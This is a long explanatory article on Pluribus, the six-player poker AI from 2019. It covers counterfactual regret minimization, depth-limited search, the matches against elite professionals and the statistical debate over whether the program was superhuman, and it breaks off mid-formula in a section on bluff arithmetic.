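# Pluribus, the 2019 six-player poker AI, and its path to CICERO

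## Computer poker up to 2018, and what six players change

Pluribus is a computer program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Noam Brown, a doctoral student, and Tuomas Sandholm, a professor of computer science, built it at Carnegie Mellon University in collaboration with Facebook AI Research. In July 2019 they reported in *Science* that it had beaten elite professionals. Facebook AI (2019) presented it as the first program to defeat leading humans at a complex game with more than two sides. Brown then worked with the group at Facebook (later Meta) that built CICERO, released in 2022, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Pluribus matters to the later work because it was the first of Brown's champion programs to work without a mathematical guarantee that holds only for two players.

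In the version of hold'em that Pluribus played, each of the six players starts a hand with $10,000. Before play begins, one player must put $50 into the pot (the small blind) and the next must put in $100 (the big blind). Everyone receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards then go face up on the table, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting each time, for four in all. On their turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the largest contribution so far) or raise (put in more than anyone else has). "No-limit" means that a raise can be as large as the player's remaining chips. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot. Otherwise it goes to the remaining player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones. The seats then rotate and everyone goes back to $10,000. Brown and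 Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this lets them treat each hand as a separate sample when they measure who is winning.

### Why an equilibrium does not lose

Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that players must act without knowing something relevant, in this case each other's cards. It is also zero-sum, meaning that the players' gains and losses add up to zero. Because the cards are hidden, a bluff loses its value once opponents expect it, and opponents will fold to a big bet if a player makes it only with strong hands. A strong chess move, by contrast, stays strong however often a player makes it. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, their 2018 paper on an earlier program, Brown and Sandholm make the general point that the value of an action depends on the probability with which a player takes it. A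 poker strategy is therefore a set of probabilities over the available actions in every possible situation.

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw with probability one third. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, rock averages zero against someone who mixes evenly, because it wins, loses and ties equally often. The same is true of paper and scissors, and so of any mixture of the three. But if a player throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who notices can throw paper every time and win an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round.

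The same protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game. Suppose the two equilibrium strategies give the first player an average of *v*, and hence the second player −*v*. By the definition of equilibrium, the second player cannot get more than −*v* by switching strategies. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the first player gets at least *v* against any opponent. If neither seat has an advantage, or the players take turns in the seats as they do in poker, *v* is zero, so an equilibrium player cannot lose on average, though they can still lose a session through bad luck.

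In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the equilibrium only breaks even on average. Poker is harder, and people make mistakes in it. In the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Brown described the approach as playing the equilibrium and waiting, since every mistake by the other side is money gained. A player could instead look for an opponent's weaknesses and exploit them, for instance by always throwing paper against someone who always throws rock. Brown and Sandholm (2019) argue against this in the Pluribus paper because the opponent can switch strategies and exploit the player in turn, and because existing techniques need too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. In Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown said the poker work aimed for a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it.

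Poker programs look for such strategies through self-play, which means they train by playing against copies of themselves. Most use a variant of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that tracks how much better the other actions would have done at each decision point.

### Two-player poker, 2015 to 2017

Two-player ("heads-up") no-limit hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, too many for a program to visit even once. Researchers therefore shrank the game, a method called abstraction. They dropped most bet sizes, treated similar hands as identical, and computed a strategy for the smaller game. Brown recalled on No Priors that the annual competition between poker programs had turned into a race to build larger programs. Researchers sorted the roughly 2.5 billion situations on the last betting round into 5,000 groups in the first year, then 30,000, then 90,000,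 and each year's larger program beat the previous one. Carnegie Mellon's entry won in 2014.

The next year the university matched an improved version, Claudico, built by Brown, Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried, against four leading specialists in the two-player game: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of them at a Pittsburgh casino between 24 April and 8 May 2015. To reduce the role of luck, pairs of humans played the same hands with the cards reversed. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead over 80,000 hands. Researchers measure such results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand (mbb/game). With a big blind of 100 chips, the humans won by about 92 mbb/game, and professionals regard 50 as sizable.

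Accounts differ on how much this proved. Spice and Watts (2015) called it a "statistical tie" in the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level though not at the usual 95%. A later thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), likewise puts the result on the edge of statistical significance. Claudico was probably the weaker player, but luck affects poker so much that even 80,000 hands were not quite enough to settle the question.

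Some of Claudico's errors came directly from the abstraction. When a human bet an amount that the small game did not contain, the program rounded it to a nearby size and then played as if the pot were a different size. In one hand that Ganzfried describes, Claudico had put in close to 10,000 chips, half its stack, but was following a strategy computed for a player who had put in about 7,000, and it folded. It needed a 25% chance of winning to make a call profitable, and its chance against the human's cards was about 33%.

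Brown drew a broader lesson about the value of thinking during play. He said on No Priors that the program had trained for two months on about a thousand processors and then acted instantly in the match, whereas the humans, in a difficult spot, would think for five seconds or a minute and come up with something better. "Instantly" is a little too strong, because Claudico did recompute its strategy during play on the last of the four betting rounds. Ganzfried reports that Polk thought its play there was the strongest part of the program, which if anything supports Brown's point.

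After the match, Brown tried to work out how much a program would gain from search, which means computing a better strategy during play for the situation it has reached. He recalls finding that adding search was worth as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger. In three years of doctoral work, he had managed a factor of about 100. He gave the 100,000 figure from memory in a conversation years later, and it refers to equivalent scale, not to how much more money a program would win. Published tests of the next program also showed that search helped, though they don't confirm the size of his estimate. Without search, that program's precomputed strategy lost to the group's 2016 competition winner by 8 ± 15 mbb/game, which is roughly even. With search, the program won by 63 ± 28 mbb/game.

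The next program, Libratus, played the early betting rounds from a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance. From the third round on, or earlier if little enough of the game remained, it computed a finer strategy during play, and it did so again whenever the opponent bet an unexpected amount. In the later rounds, this mostly eliminated the rounding errors that had hurt Claudico.

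Solving part of a poker game in isolation is risky, because the right play there depends on what the player would have done elsewhere with other cards. Claudico assumed that its opponent had followed the precomputed strategy up to that point. Libratus instead let the simulated opponent choose, for each hand it might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the hand's value under the blueprint. The new strategy then had to be about as good as the old one against every possible hand. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates of those values are off by at most Δ, the result loses at most 2Δ more to a worst-case opponent than the best strategy available for that part of the game. In one of their experiments on reduced versions of poker, the older method raised the worst-case loss from 41 to 397 mbb/game, while the safe method cut it to about 10.

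In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Kim and Les, who had faced Claudico, and two other specialists, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Each night it added responses to bet sizes that the humans had been using against it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips, or 147 mbb/game. This time the result was statistically significant (p = 0.0002), and each of the four humans lost.

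A second group, mainly at the University of Alberta and Charles University in Prague, had made similar progress with a different method. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that stores no complete strategy. At each decision it solves the current situation afresh, looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of everything beyond. The network was trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations. Late in 2016 DeepStack won by 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. This margin is much larger than Libratus's, but the two programs faced different opponents. Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. Both programs were designed to approximate an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum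 game.

### What goes wrong with more players

Six-player poker is difficult partly because of its size. When Libratus searched, it searched to the end of the hand, and the remaining game grows exponentially with the number of players. Facebook AI judged that the earlier techniques could not have scaled to six-player poker even with 10,000 times as much computing power. Pluribus therefore needed a depth-limited search, which stops at a chosen point before the end of the hand.

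The theoretical problem is separate, and more computing power would not solve it. The argument that an equilibrium cannot lose assumes a single opponent, so that whatever the opponent fails to gain, the equilibrium player keeps. The argument fails with a third player, because one opponent can change strategy, gain nothing by it, and still cost the equilibrium player money, which the third player collects. In their Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm listed the absence of collusion and "kingmaker" situations, in which a bad player makes a mediocre one look good, among the advantages of two-player poker.

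Equilibria are also hard to find. Every finite game has at least one, but no efficient algorithm is known for computing one in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and computer scientists would be very surprised if one existed. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be turned into one by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels out the other two players' total. An algorithm that solved the new game would also solve the original. Approximating an equilibrium is also hard in general, and Brown and Sandholm note that with more than two players, even the best complete algorithm can handle only a handful of possible strategies per player.

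Even if each player could compute an equilibrium exactly, playing it might still be a poor idea. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which all the players simultaneously choose a spot on a ring and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. Suppose there are three players, the ring is a clock face, and each player's score is the distance in hours to the nearest rival. If they stand at 12, 4 and 8, everyone scores 4, and nobody can do better by moving alone because each is already in the middle of the wider gap between the other two. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is every other even spacing, such as 1, 5 and 9. A continuous ring has infinitely many of them.

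If the three players choose separately, they can pick different equilibria. Suppose the first picks 12, 4 and 8 and takes 12, the second picks 1, 5 and 9 and takes 1, and the third picks 2, 6 and 10 and takes 6. Each has played a part in an equilibrium, but the first two are an hour apart and score only 1 each. The first player would do better at half past nine, three and a half hours from either neighbour. Even if the players keep to whole hours, and choose at random among the equilibria and the places in them, they have only a 1 in 72 chance of ending up evenly spaced. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because each equilibrium strategy secures its player's share whichever equilibrium the other player chose.

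The Lemonade Stand game is almost pure coordination and poker is not, so the example doesn't show how much the problem matters in poker. Facebook AI points out that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude, which may make it one of the milder cases. Self-play had also done reasonably well already in some games with more than two players, although there are small games in which the common self-play algorithms never settle on a sensible strategy.

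Brown and Sandholm responded by no longer aiming for an equilibrium. For six-player poker, they wrote, "our goal should not be a specific game-theoretic solution concept". They wanted a program that consistently beats human opponents in practice, including elite professionals. They kept CFR, knowing that it isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, so they could not argue in advance that the program could not lose. They would have to show Pluribus's strength by playing it against people, and 80,000 hands of poker had once been too few for a conclusive result.

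## 2018 to 2019: how Pluribus chose its actions

Pluribus relied on two computations. Before the matches, Brown and Sandholm used self-play to produce a blueprint strategy, without using any hands played by humans or other programs. During play, Pluribus searched for a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes the program as self-play combined with search. Libratus had worked along similar lines, and most of the new work in Pluribus went into reducing the computation enough to make both steps practical with six players.

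### Abstraction

A player in no-limit hold'em can raise by any whole-dollar amount, up to $10,000. Pluribus considered between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision, besides folding and calling. Its blueprint had the widest choice of sizes in the first betting round. In the last two rounds, the first raise could be half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's remaining chips, and later raises could be only the whole pot or all remaining chips. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that they picked the sizes by hand after looking at which ones earlier versions of Pluribus had used. Pluribus therefore relied on some human judgement, although it didn't learn from human play.

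The blueprint also had to simplify the cards. On the first round there are only 169 different starting hands, because a two and a six of spades are worth as much as a two and a six of hearts. The blueprint treated each of the 169 separately. By the last round there are 2,428,287,420 distinct situations, which the blueprint sorted into 200 buckets, averaging about 12 million situations each. It played every situation in a bucket the same way. A ten-high straight and a nine-high straight, for example, might share a bucket.

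The blueprint's 200 groups were very coarse. Programs in the annual competition had used as many as 90,000 on the last round. Pluribus could manage with so few because it never played directly from the blueprint after the first round. When it searched, it kept every card situation in the current round separate and grouped similar hands only when looking ahead to later rounds, with 500 groups for each.

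### Computing the blueprint

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in 2007, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. For each action at each decision point, the algorithm keeps a running total called the regret. On every pass through the game (an iteration), it adds to this total what the action would have earned minus what the player's current mixture of actions earned on average. A positive regret means the player would have done better so far by always choosing that action.

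Regret matching turns these totals into the next strategy. It ignores actions with negative regret and plays the others in proportion to their regrets. If no action has a positive regret, it gives every action the same probability, which is why training starts with random play. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. The algorithm can therefore handle each decision point separately.

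Going through every possible hand on each iteration would still take far too long, so Monte Carlo CFR goes through a random sample instead. Pluribus used a form called external sampling, which Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues described in 2009 in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. The algorithm draws the cards and the opponents' actions at random, but tries every action of the one player whose strategy it is updating. On average, the regrets change by the same amount as in the full calculation. In a one-card version of poker with a 500-card deck, this cut the time per iteration from 28 seconds to 99 microseconds, while increasing the number of iterations needed by only a constant factor.

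In Pluribus's training, an iteration began with one of the six players and a simulated deal. At each of that player's decisions, the algorithm followed every available action to the end of the hand. It could simulate the replies because all six players were copies of the program, so it knew their strategies. It then updated the regret R(a) of each action a:

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v

Here v(a) is what action a turned out to be worth, and v is the average of v(a) over all the actions, weighted by how likely the player was to choose each one.

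Suppose the regrets for folding, calling and raising are −50, 30 and 90. The positive regrets add up to 120, so the player folds with probability 0, calls with probability 30/120 = 25% and raises with probability 90/120 = 75%. Now suppose that on this iteration folding is worth 0, calling 20 and raising −10. The player's average value is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−10) = −2.5. Folding did 2.5 better than that, calling 22.5 better and raising 7.5 worse, so the regrets become −47.5, 52.5 and 82.5. The positive regrets now add up to 135, so the new probabilities are 0, 38.9% and 61.1%. Raising lost money this time, but it is still the most likely action because it had built up more regret in earlier iterations.

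In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies played during training approaches an equilibrium. With six players, the result is weaker. Over the whole of training, each player does about as well as it would have done by playing the best single fixed strategy against the same sequence of opponents.

Early results can also outweigh later ones for too long. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives the example of a choice between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first iteration, the player picks each with probability one third and averages about −333,333, which leaves the first two actions with nearly equal regrets of about 333,333 and 333,334. The gap then grows by only one point per iteration, so ordinary CFR takes 471,407 iterations before it always picks the action worth 1.

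Their solution, Linear CFR, counts the first iteration once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. After T iterations, the first makes up 2/(T² + T) of the total instead of 1/T. In the example, 970 iterations are enough, because 1 + 2 + … + 970 is about 471,000. Poker is full of very costly mistakes, such as risking a whole stack for a small pot. In tests on two-player hold'em, linear weighting helped most when the pot was small compared with the players' stacks. Pluribus approximated this weighting by multiplying all regrets every ten minutes by a factor that started at 1/2 and rose to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Brown and Sandholm stopped this after 400 minutes, when the multiplications were taking more time than they saved.

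The program saved further time by skipping bad actions. After the first 200 minutes, in 95% of iterations, it ignored actions with a regret below −300,000,000. It still tried them in the other 5%, in case they had improved. It never skipped actions in the last betting round or actions that end the hand at once, because skipping those saves little time.

Skipping also made the buckets more useful. On the second round, a single strategy has to serve every card situation in a bucket, an average of 6,434. Many of these involve hands a good player would already have folded. Once the program visited those only 5% as often, the bucket's strategy could fit the hands that do get that far. This matters more with six players than with two, because good players at a six-player table fold most of their hands early.

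The blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and needed less than 512 GB of memory. Baby Tartanian8, the program with which Brown and Sandholm had won the 2016 computer poker competition, needed about two million core hours for the two-player game. They put the price of the blueprint at about $144 at the cloud rates of the time, but this covers only the final run, not the earlier versions that had guided the choice of raise sizes. A larger blueprint would have played better, but they wanted a compressed copy to fit on a machine with 128 GB of memory during play.

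### Why ordinary lookahead fails

Pluribus usually followed the blueprint on the first betting round. It searched in that round only if an opponent's raise differed by more than $100 from every size in the blueprint and at most four players were left in the hand. Otherwise, it rounded a raise that wasn't in the blueprint to a nearby size. From the second round on, it always searched.

A chess program looks several moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and picks the move that leads to the best one. This works because a chess position's value doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In poker, the value does depend on how the players got there, and rock-paper-scissors shows why this is a problem. In a version where the first player chooses a throw in secret and the second then chooses without seeing it, the first player might look one move ahead and assume that the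 second will play the equilibrium strategy, which is to choose each throw one third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the search could choose rock every time. The second player could then win every round by always throwing paper.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every throw has an expected value of exactly zero. Those three zeros are not enough to work out the equilibrium probabilities, so more accurate value estimates would not help. The search must also account for how the opponent could respond.

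Their method lets the opponent choose, at the point where the lookahead stops, which of several strategies to follow for the rest of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, these could be always throwing rock, always throwing paper and always throwing scissors. If the searching player always throws rock, the simulated opponent chooses to always throw paper, and the plan scores −1. The search ends up throwing each a third of the time. The opponent has to make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them, so they can't respond to a throw they haven't seen.

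Brown and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games this leads to an equilibrium strategy if the opponent has enough continuation strategies and the search uses their exact values against equilibrium play. In practice they used ten or fewer and estimated the values from a blueprint. Even a short list allows many responses, because the opponent chooses separately at each stopping point. With ten strategies and 100 such points, there are 10<sup>100</sup> combinations.

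Modicum, a two-player program used to test the method, needed 700 core hours of training and played on a 4-core processor. Without search, its blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 ± 13 mbb/game. When Modicum searched but assumed a single continuation, it lost by 10 ± 8. With several continuations, it won by 6 ± 5. Most of the improvement against this opponent therefore came from search itself. But Baby Tartanian8 played a fixed strategy and could not adapt to exploit a lopsided one, so the match was a poor test of whether the extra continuations made Modicum harder to exploit.

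A second experiment measured losses against the strongest possible opponent, in a version of hold'em that ends after two betting rounds. Search with a single continuation did worse than rounding the opponent's bet to a size in the blueprint. With 16 continuations, search did almost as well as if the blueprint had included the bet.

### The search in Pluribus

In Modicum, only the opponent could choose a continuation, and the searching player was tied to the blueprint. This gave the opponent an advantage that real opponents don't have, and made Modicum too cautious. Pluribus let every player still in the hand, including itself, choose from four continuations: the blueprint, and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, Pluribus multiplied the probability of folding by 5 at every decision, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

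Suppose that the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%. Multiplying the first number by 5 gives 100, 50 and 30, which add up to 180. Dividing each by 180 gives 55.6%, 27.8% and 16.7%. The other versions work the same way:

| Continuation strategy | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Towards folding | 55.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Towards calling | 6.7% | 83.3% | 10% |
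| Towards raising | 9.1% | 22.7% | 68.2% |

The players could also mix the four continuation strategies. The search treated the choice among them as another action in the game and solved for it with CFR.

These choices mattered only early in a hand. A search on the first round stopped at the end of that round. On the second round, if more than two players had reached it, the search stopped at the start of the third round or right after a second raise, whichever came first. In all other cases Pluribus searched to the end of the hand, as Libratus had.

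Before searching, Pluribus had to estimate which cards each player might hold. For each player, it stored a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards (52 × 51 / 2), starting at 1/1,326. At the end of each betting round, it updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the hands most likely to lead to the observed actions. For example, a player can hold two aces in 6 ways and a seven and a two in 16. If the strategy always raises with the aces but raises only 10% of the time with the seven and two, then after a raise the ratio is 6 to 1.6, so the aces are almost four times as likely as the seven and two.

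Pluribus also tracked how likely it was to hold each possible hand, as judged by an outside observer. Before acting, it computed a strategy for every hand it could be holding, then looked up the action for its real cards. Planning for its real cards alone could have made it too easy for opponents to infer them from its bets.

When an opponent bet an amount that the search had not included, Pluribus added that bet and searched again from the beginning of the betting round. Searching from the latest bet would have taken less computation, but starting over allowed for the possibility that the opponents had played differently earlier in the round than Pluribus had assumed. However, Pluribus held fixed the actions it had already taken with its real hand. Otherwise, the new solution might have ruled out an action Pluribus had just taken, and the strategy it gave for the next action could have been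 nonsense.

### Searching without a guarantee

Pluribus updated its probabilities by assuming, much as Claudico had, that its opponents had been playing the strategy it had computed for them. Researchers call this "unsafe" search. It has no guarantee even with two players, because a real opponent can play differently and profit from the false assumption.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows how this can go wrong in a coin game. The first player sees how a coin has landed and can either sell it or play on. Selling earns 50 cents for heads and costs 50 cents for tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Suppose that in the blueprint, the first player plays on with 75% of heads and 50% of tails. Unsafe search then calculates a 60% chance of heads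 and always guesses heads. The first player can exploit this by always selling heads and always playing on with tails, for an average gain of 75 cents. If the second player guessed heads 25% of the time instead, the first player could average no more than zero.

Unsafe search did much better on reduced versions of poker than this example suggests. In eight of nine tests, it lowered the worst-case loss compared with the blueprint, and in two of them it did better than every alternative. In the ninth, it raised the loss almost tenfold.

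Brown and Sandholm accepted the risk because careful unsafe search tends to win more in actual play than the safe methods. It was also about four times faster in six-player poker, since it can leave out any hand that a player would certainly have folded by then. The guarantees they gave up apply only to two-player zero-sum games anyway. They expected restarting from the beginning of the round to limit the danger, because unsafe search had usually performed well when it began just after new shared cards were dealt. But the bad result came from a search that began at such a point, so this precaution doesn't rule out a similar failure.

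Pluribus also departed from the theory by acting on the strategy from CFR's last iteration, whereas CFR's two-player guarantee applies to the average strategy over all iterations. The average still includes traces of bad actions from early in the calculation, which the last iteration mostly avoids. Using the last iteration makes a program easier to exploit in principle, but Brown and Sandholm judged that its strategy was too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice.

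Pluribus used two processors and less than 128 GB of memory to choose its actions, while Libratus had used 100 processors. A single search took between 1 and 33 seconds. Playing against copies of itself, Pluribus averaged 20 seconds per hand, about twice as fast as professionals usually play.

Brown and Sandholm considered depth-limited search the most important of their improvements, and estimated that it reduced the computing power and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. That is plausible given the earlier two-player work, where searching to the end of a two-round version of hold'em would have meant solving a game about 10,000 times larger. The difference grows with more players. They suspected that linear weighting had sped up training about threefold and the changes to skipping about twofold. None of these figures shows how much money a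 technique won. They wrote that measuring the effect of each innovation would have been too expensive, because no-limit poker involves so much luck and experiments against people take so much time and money. They tested only the complete program against professionals.

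## July 2019: the matches against professionals and the debate about bluffing

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, one with five professionals and one copy of the program, and the other with one professional and five copies. All the professionals had won more than $1 million at poker.

The match against one copy of Pluribus lasted 10,000 hands over 12 days and involved thirteen professionals. They included Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, the four players Libratus had beaten in 2017, and Greg Merson, who won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2012. Five played at a time, depending on who was available. Each human kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study one another's habits without knowing who was who. Brown and Sandholm did not disguise Pluribus. The players could take as long as they liked over each decision, but could not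 use software to help them or collude.

Facebook provided $50,000 for the players to share. They earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their results, with an average of $1. At their usual pace of about 180 hands an hour across four tables, that comes to between $72 and $288 an hour. This gave them a reason to play well, though the sums were small for people with seven-figure winnings.

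Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series main event in 2000, each played 5,000 hands from home against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies could not collude against the human, because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were and never adjusted its play to them.

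### Taking out the luck

In 2015, 80,000 hands were not quite enough to show that humans were better than Claudico. In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch, Schmid and colleagues used that match to illustrate the problem and proposed a way to get a clear answer from fewer hands. Brown and Sandholm adapted their method for six players.

AIVAT starts from a rough estimate of what each situation is worth. Suppose that before the last card Pluribus's estimated average winnings are $100, and a lucky card raises them to $900. AIVAT then subtracts $800 from Pluribus's result for the hand. If a bad card had lowered the estimate to −$300, AIVAT would have added $400.

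AIVAT adjusts for the program's own random choices in the same way. Suppose Pluribus bets half the time and checks (passes without betting) half the time, and the estimates are $200 for betting and $100 for checking. The average is $150, so AIVAT subtracts $50 when Pluribus bets and adds $50 when it checks. Pluribus also computed a strategy for every hand it could have held, so AIVAT can average over those hands instead of using only the one it was dealt.

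The corrections average to zero even if the estimates are poor, because the probabilities of the cards and of Pluribus's actions are known exactly. Poor estimates remove less of the luck. AIVAT cannot correct for the humans' choices, since nobody knows the probabilities behind them. Brown and Sandholm report that AIVAT reduced the variance about ninefold, so the standard error (the typical error due to luck) was about a third as large.

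Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, mention that Pluribus lost chips overall in the match against the 13 professionals and came out ahead only after the AIVAT correction. The loss is weak evidence against Pluribus's skill. Without the correction, the standard error would have been roughly 75 mbb/game, so a program that really wins 48 mbb/game would be behind after 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time.

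Kim and Sandholm also show how someone could misuse the method. By choosing the estimates after seeing the results, they made every player in the published Pluribus hands appear to win by more than 2,000 mbb/game. With other estimates, they obtained "significant" evidence that the same player had both won and lost. Researchers should therefore fix the estimates before they look at the data. Kim and Sandholm say the 2019 results were correct, but Sandholm also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the calculation, because the published hands don't include the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Without them, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards.

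### The results

The table gives Pluribus's winnings after the correction for luck. The p-value is the probability that a break-even program would do at least this well by chance.

| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
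| Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | about 0.31 |

Loeliger, whom many people consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, had been one of the 13 professionals. He also played against five copies of Pluribus, but finished too late for the *Science* paper. Facebook (2019) reported that he lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0. The p-value in the table follows from those two numbers. His loss, like Ferguson's, was too small to rule out luck. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less than Elias through luck, skill or his cautious habit of folding in unfamiliar spots.

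Facebook gives p = 0.021 for the match against the 13 professionals, while Brown and Sandholm give 0.028. The difference is probably due to 13 hands that the humans played beyond the planned number. Brown and Sandholm left these out but report that including them would raise the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game. Dividing that by the standard error of 25.0 gives 2.04, which corresponds to p = 0.021. Leaving the extra hands out was more careful and made the published result slightly weaker.

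### Was Pluribus superhuman?

Facebook used "superhuman" to mean that a program beats human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. Brown and Sandholm argued that Pluribus met this standard because its win rate against very strong opponents was very high for six-player poker. Facebook calculated that Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. Professionals typically expect to win less than that even when some of their opponents are amateurs.

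The evidence that Pluribus beat the 13 professionals is weaker than the one-tailed test suggests. That test checks only whether Pluribus was winning, which is reasonable when the claim is that a program wins, but it makes the threshold easier to pass. The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game, so it just includes zero.

The match against Elias and Ferguson strengthens the evidence that Pluribus had a real advantage. Combining the tests from the two formats with equal weight gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the hypothesis that it had no advantage in either, or 0.004 with Loeliger's match included. Pluribus was very probably a winning player against elite professionals, although the size of its advantage is uncertain.

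The match did not show that Pluribus was better than every one of the professionals. Because poker is zero-sum, its profit of 47.7 mbb/game means that the five humans at the table lost an average of about 9.5 each, but one of them could still have been winning more than Pluribus. Six of the 13 professionals finished ahead after a more modest correction for luck. The one who played most often won 141.8 mbb/game over 9,121 hands, about three times Pluribus's rate. But that result's standard error was 85.8, and none of the 13 results was more than two standard errors from zero, so they are too uncertain to rank the humans against one another.

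Brown went further in an interview for Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* (2019), calling Pluribus the best six-player no-limit hold'em player in the world. The matches don't establish that, and the tie with Loeliger is some evidence against it.

Pluribus also played a fixed strategy. If an opponent folded too often, a good human would start bluffing them more, but Pluribus would not adjust, so it may have won less from weak players than a strong human would. A fixed strategy is also easier for opponents to study, and they had thousands of hands in which to look for weaknesses. Les said that despite his best efforts he couldn't find a way to exploit it. Brown took this as evidence that the program had no weaknesses people could use. But twelve days is a short time to study a poker player, and nobody tested whether professionals could do better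 after months with the published hands.

The professionals who commented were impressed. Elias, who had also played against early versions, said the program went from "a beatable mediocre player" to competing with the world's best within a few weeks. Ferguson found it hard to work out what cards it held, and thought it was very good at getting paid for its strong hands. Most of these remarks reached the public through Facebook and Carnegie Mellon. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved, called the result "certainly a notable milestone" in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019). He said the methods were already known to work fairly well with three players, but it hadn't been clear that they would reach the highest professional level.

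Pluribus's play matched the professionals' view that limping (entering a hand by just calling the big blind) is a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already paid half that amount. It had tried limping early in training and gradually dropped it. But some of its other habits surprised the professionals. It often made "donk bets", calling at the end of one betting round and then opening the betting in the next, which most professionals regard as a weak play. Michael Gagliano, another of the 13, said that some of its plays, especially its bet sizes, were ones that "humans simply are not making at all".

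Others have since used the hands as data. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands*, a 2023 paper on how to write down hands so that a computer can read them, cites a program that a developer named Wang wrote for the Pluribus records. Kim and Sandholm used 10,000 of the hands to test an extension of AIVAT that accounts for the uncertainty in its estimates. The extension reduced the number of hands needed for a conclusion by up to 43%, though it may introduce some bias.

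Researchers have also tested language models on poker with more than two players. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that even the leading models of the time could not play competently when given only instructions or a few examples. The models had seen few high-quality poker hands in training, and further training on poker improved their play.

### The arithmetic of a bluff

Suppose two players are left on the last betting round and the pot is $100. One of them bets $100. The other holds a middling hand that beats a bluff but loses to anything else. Calling risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus the bet. If a fraction *b* of the bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

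200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

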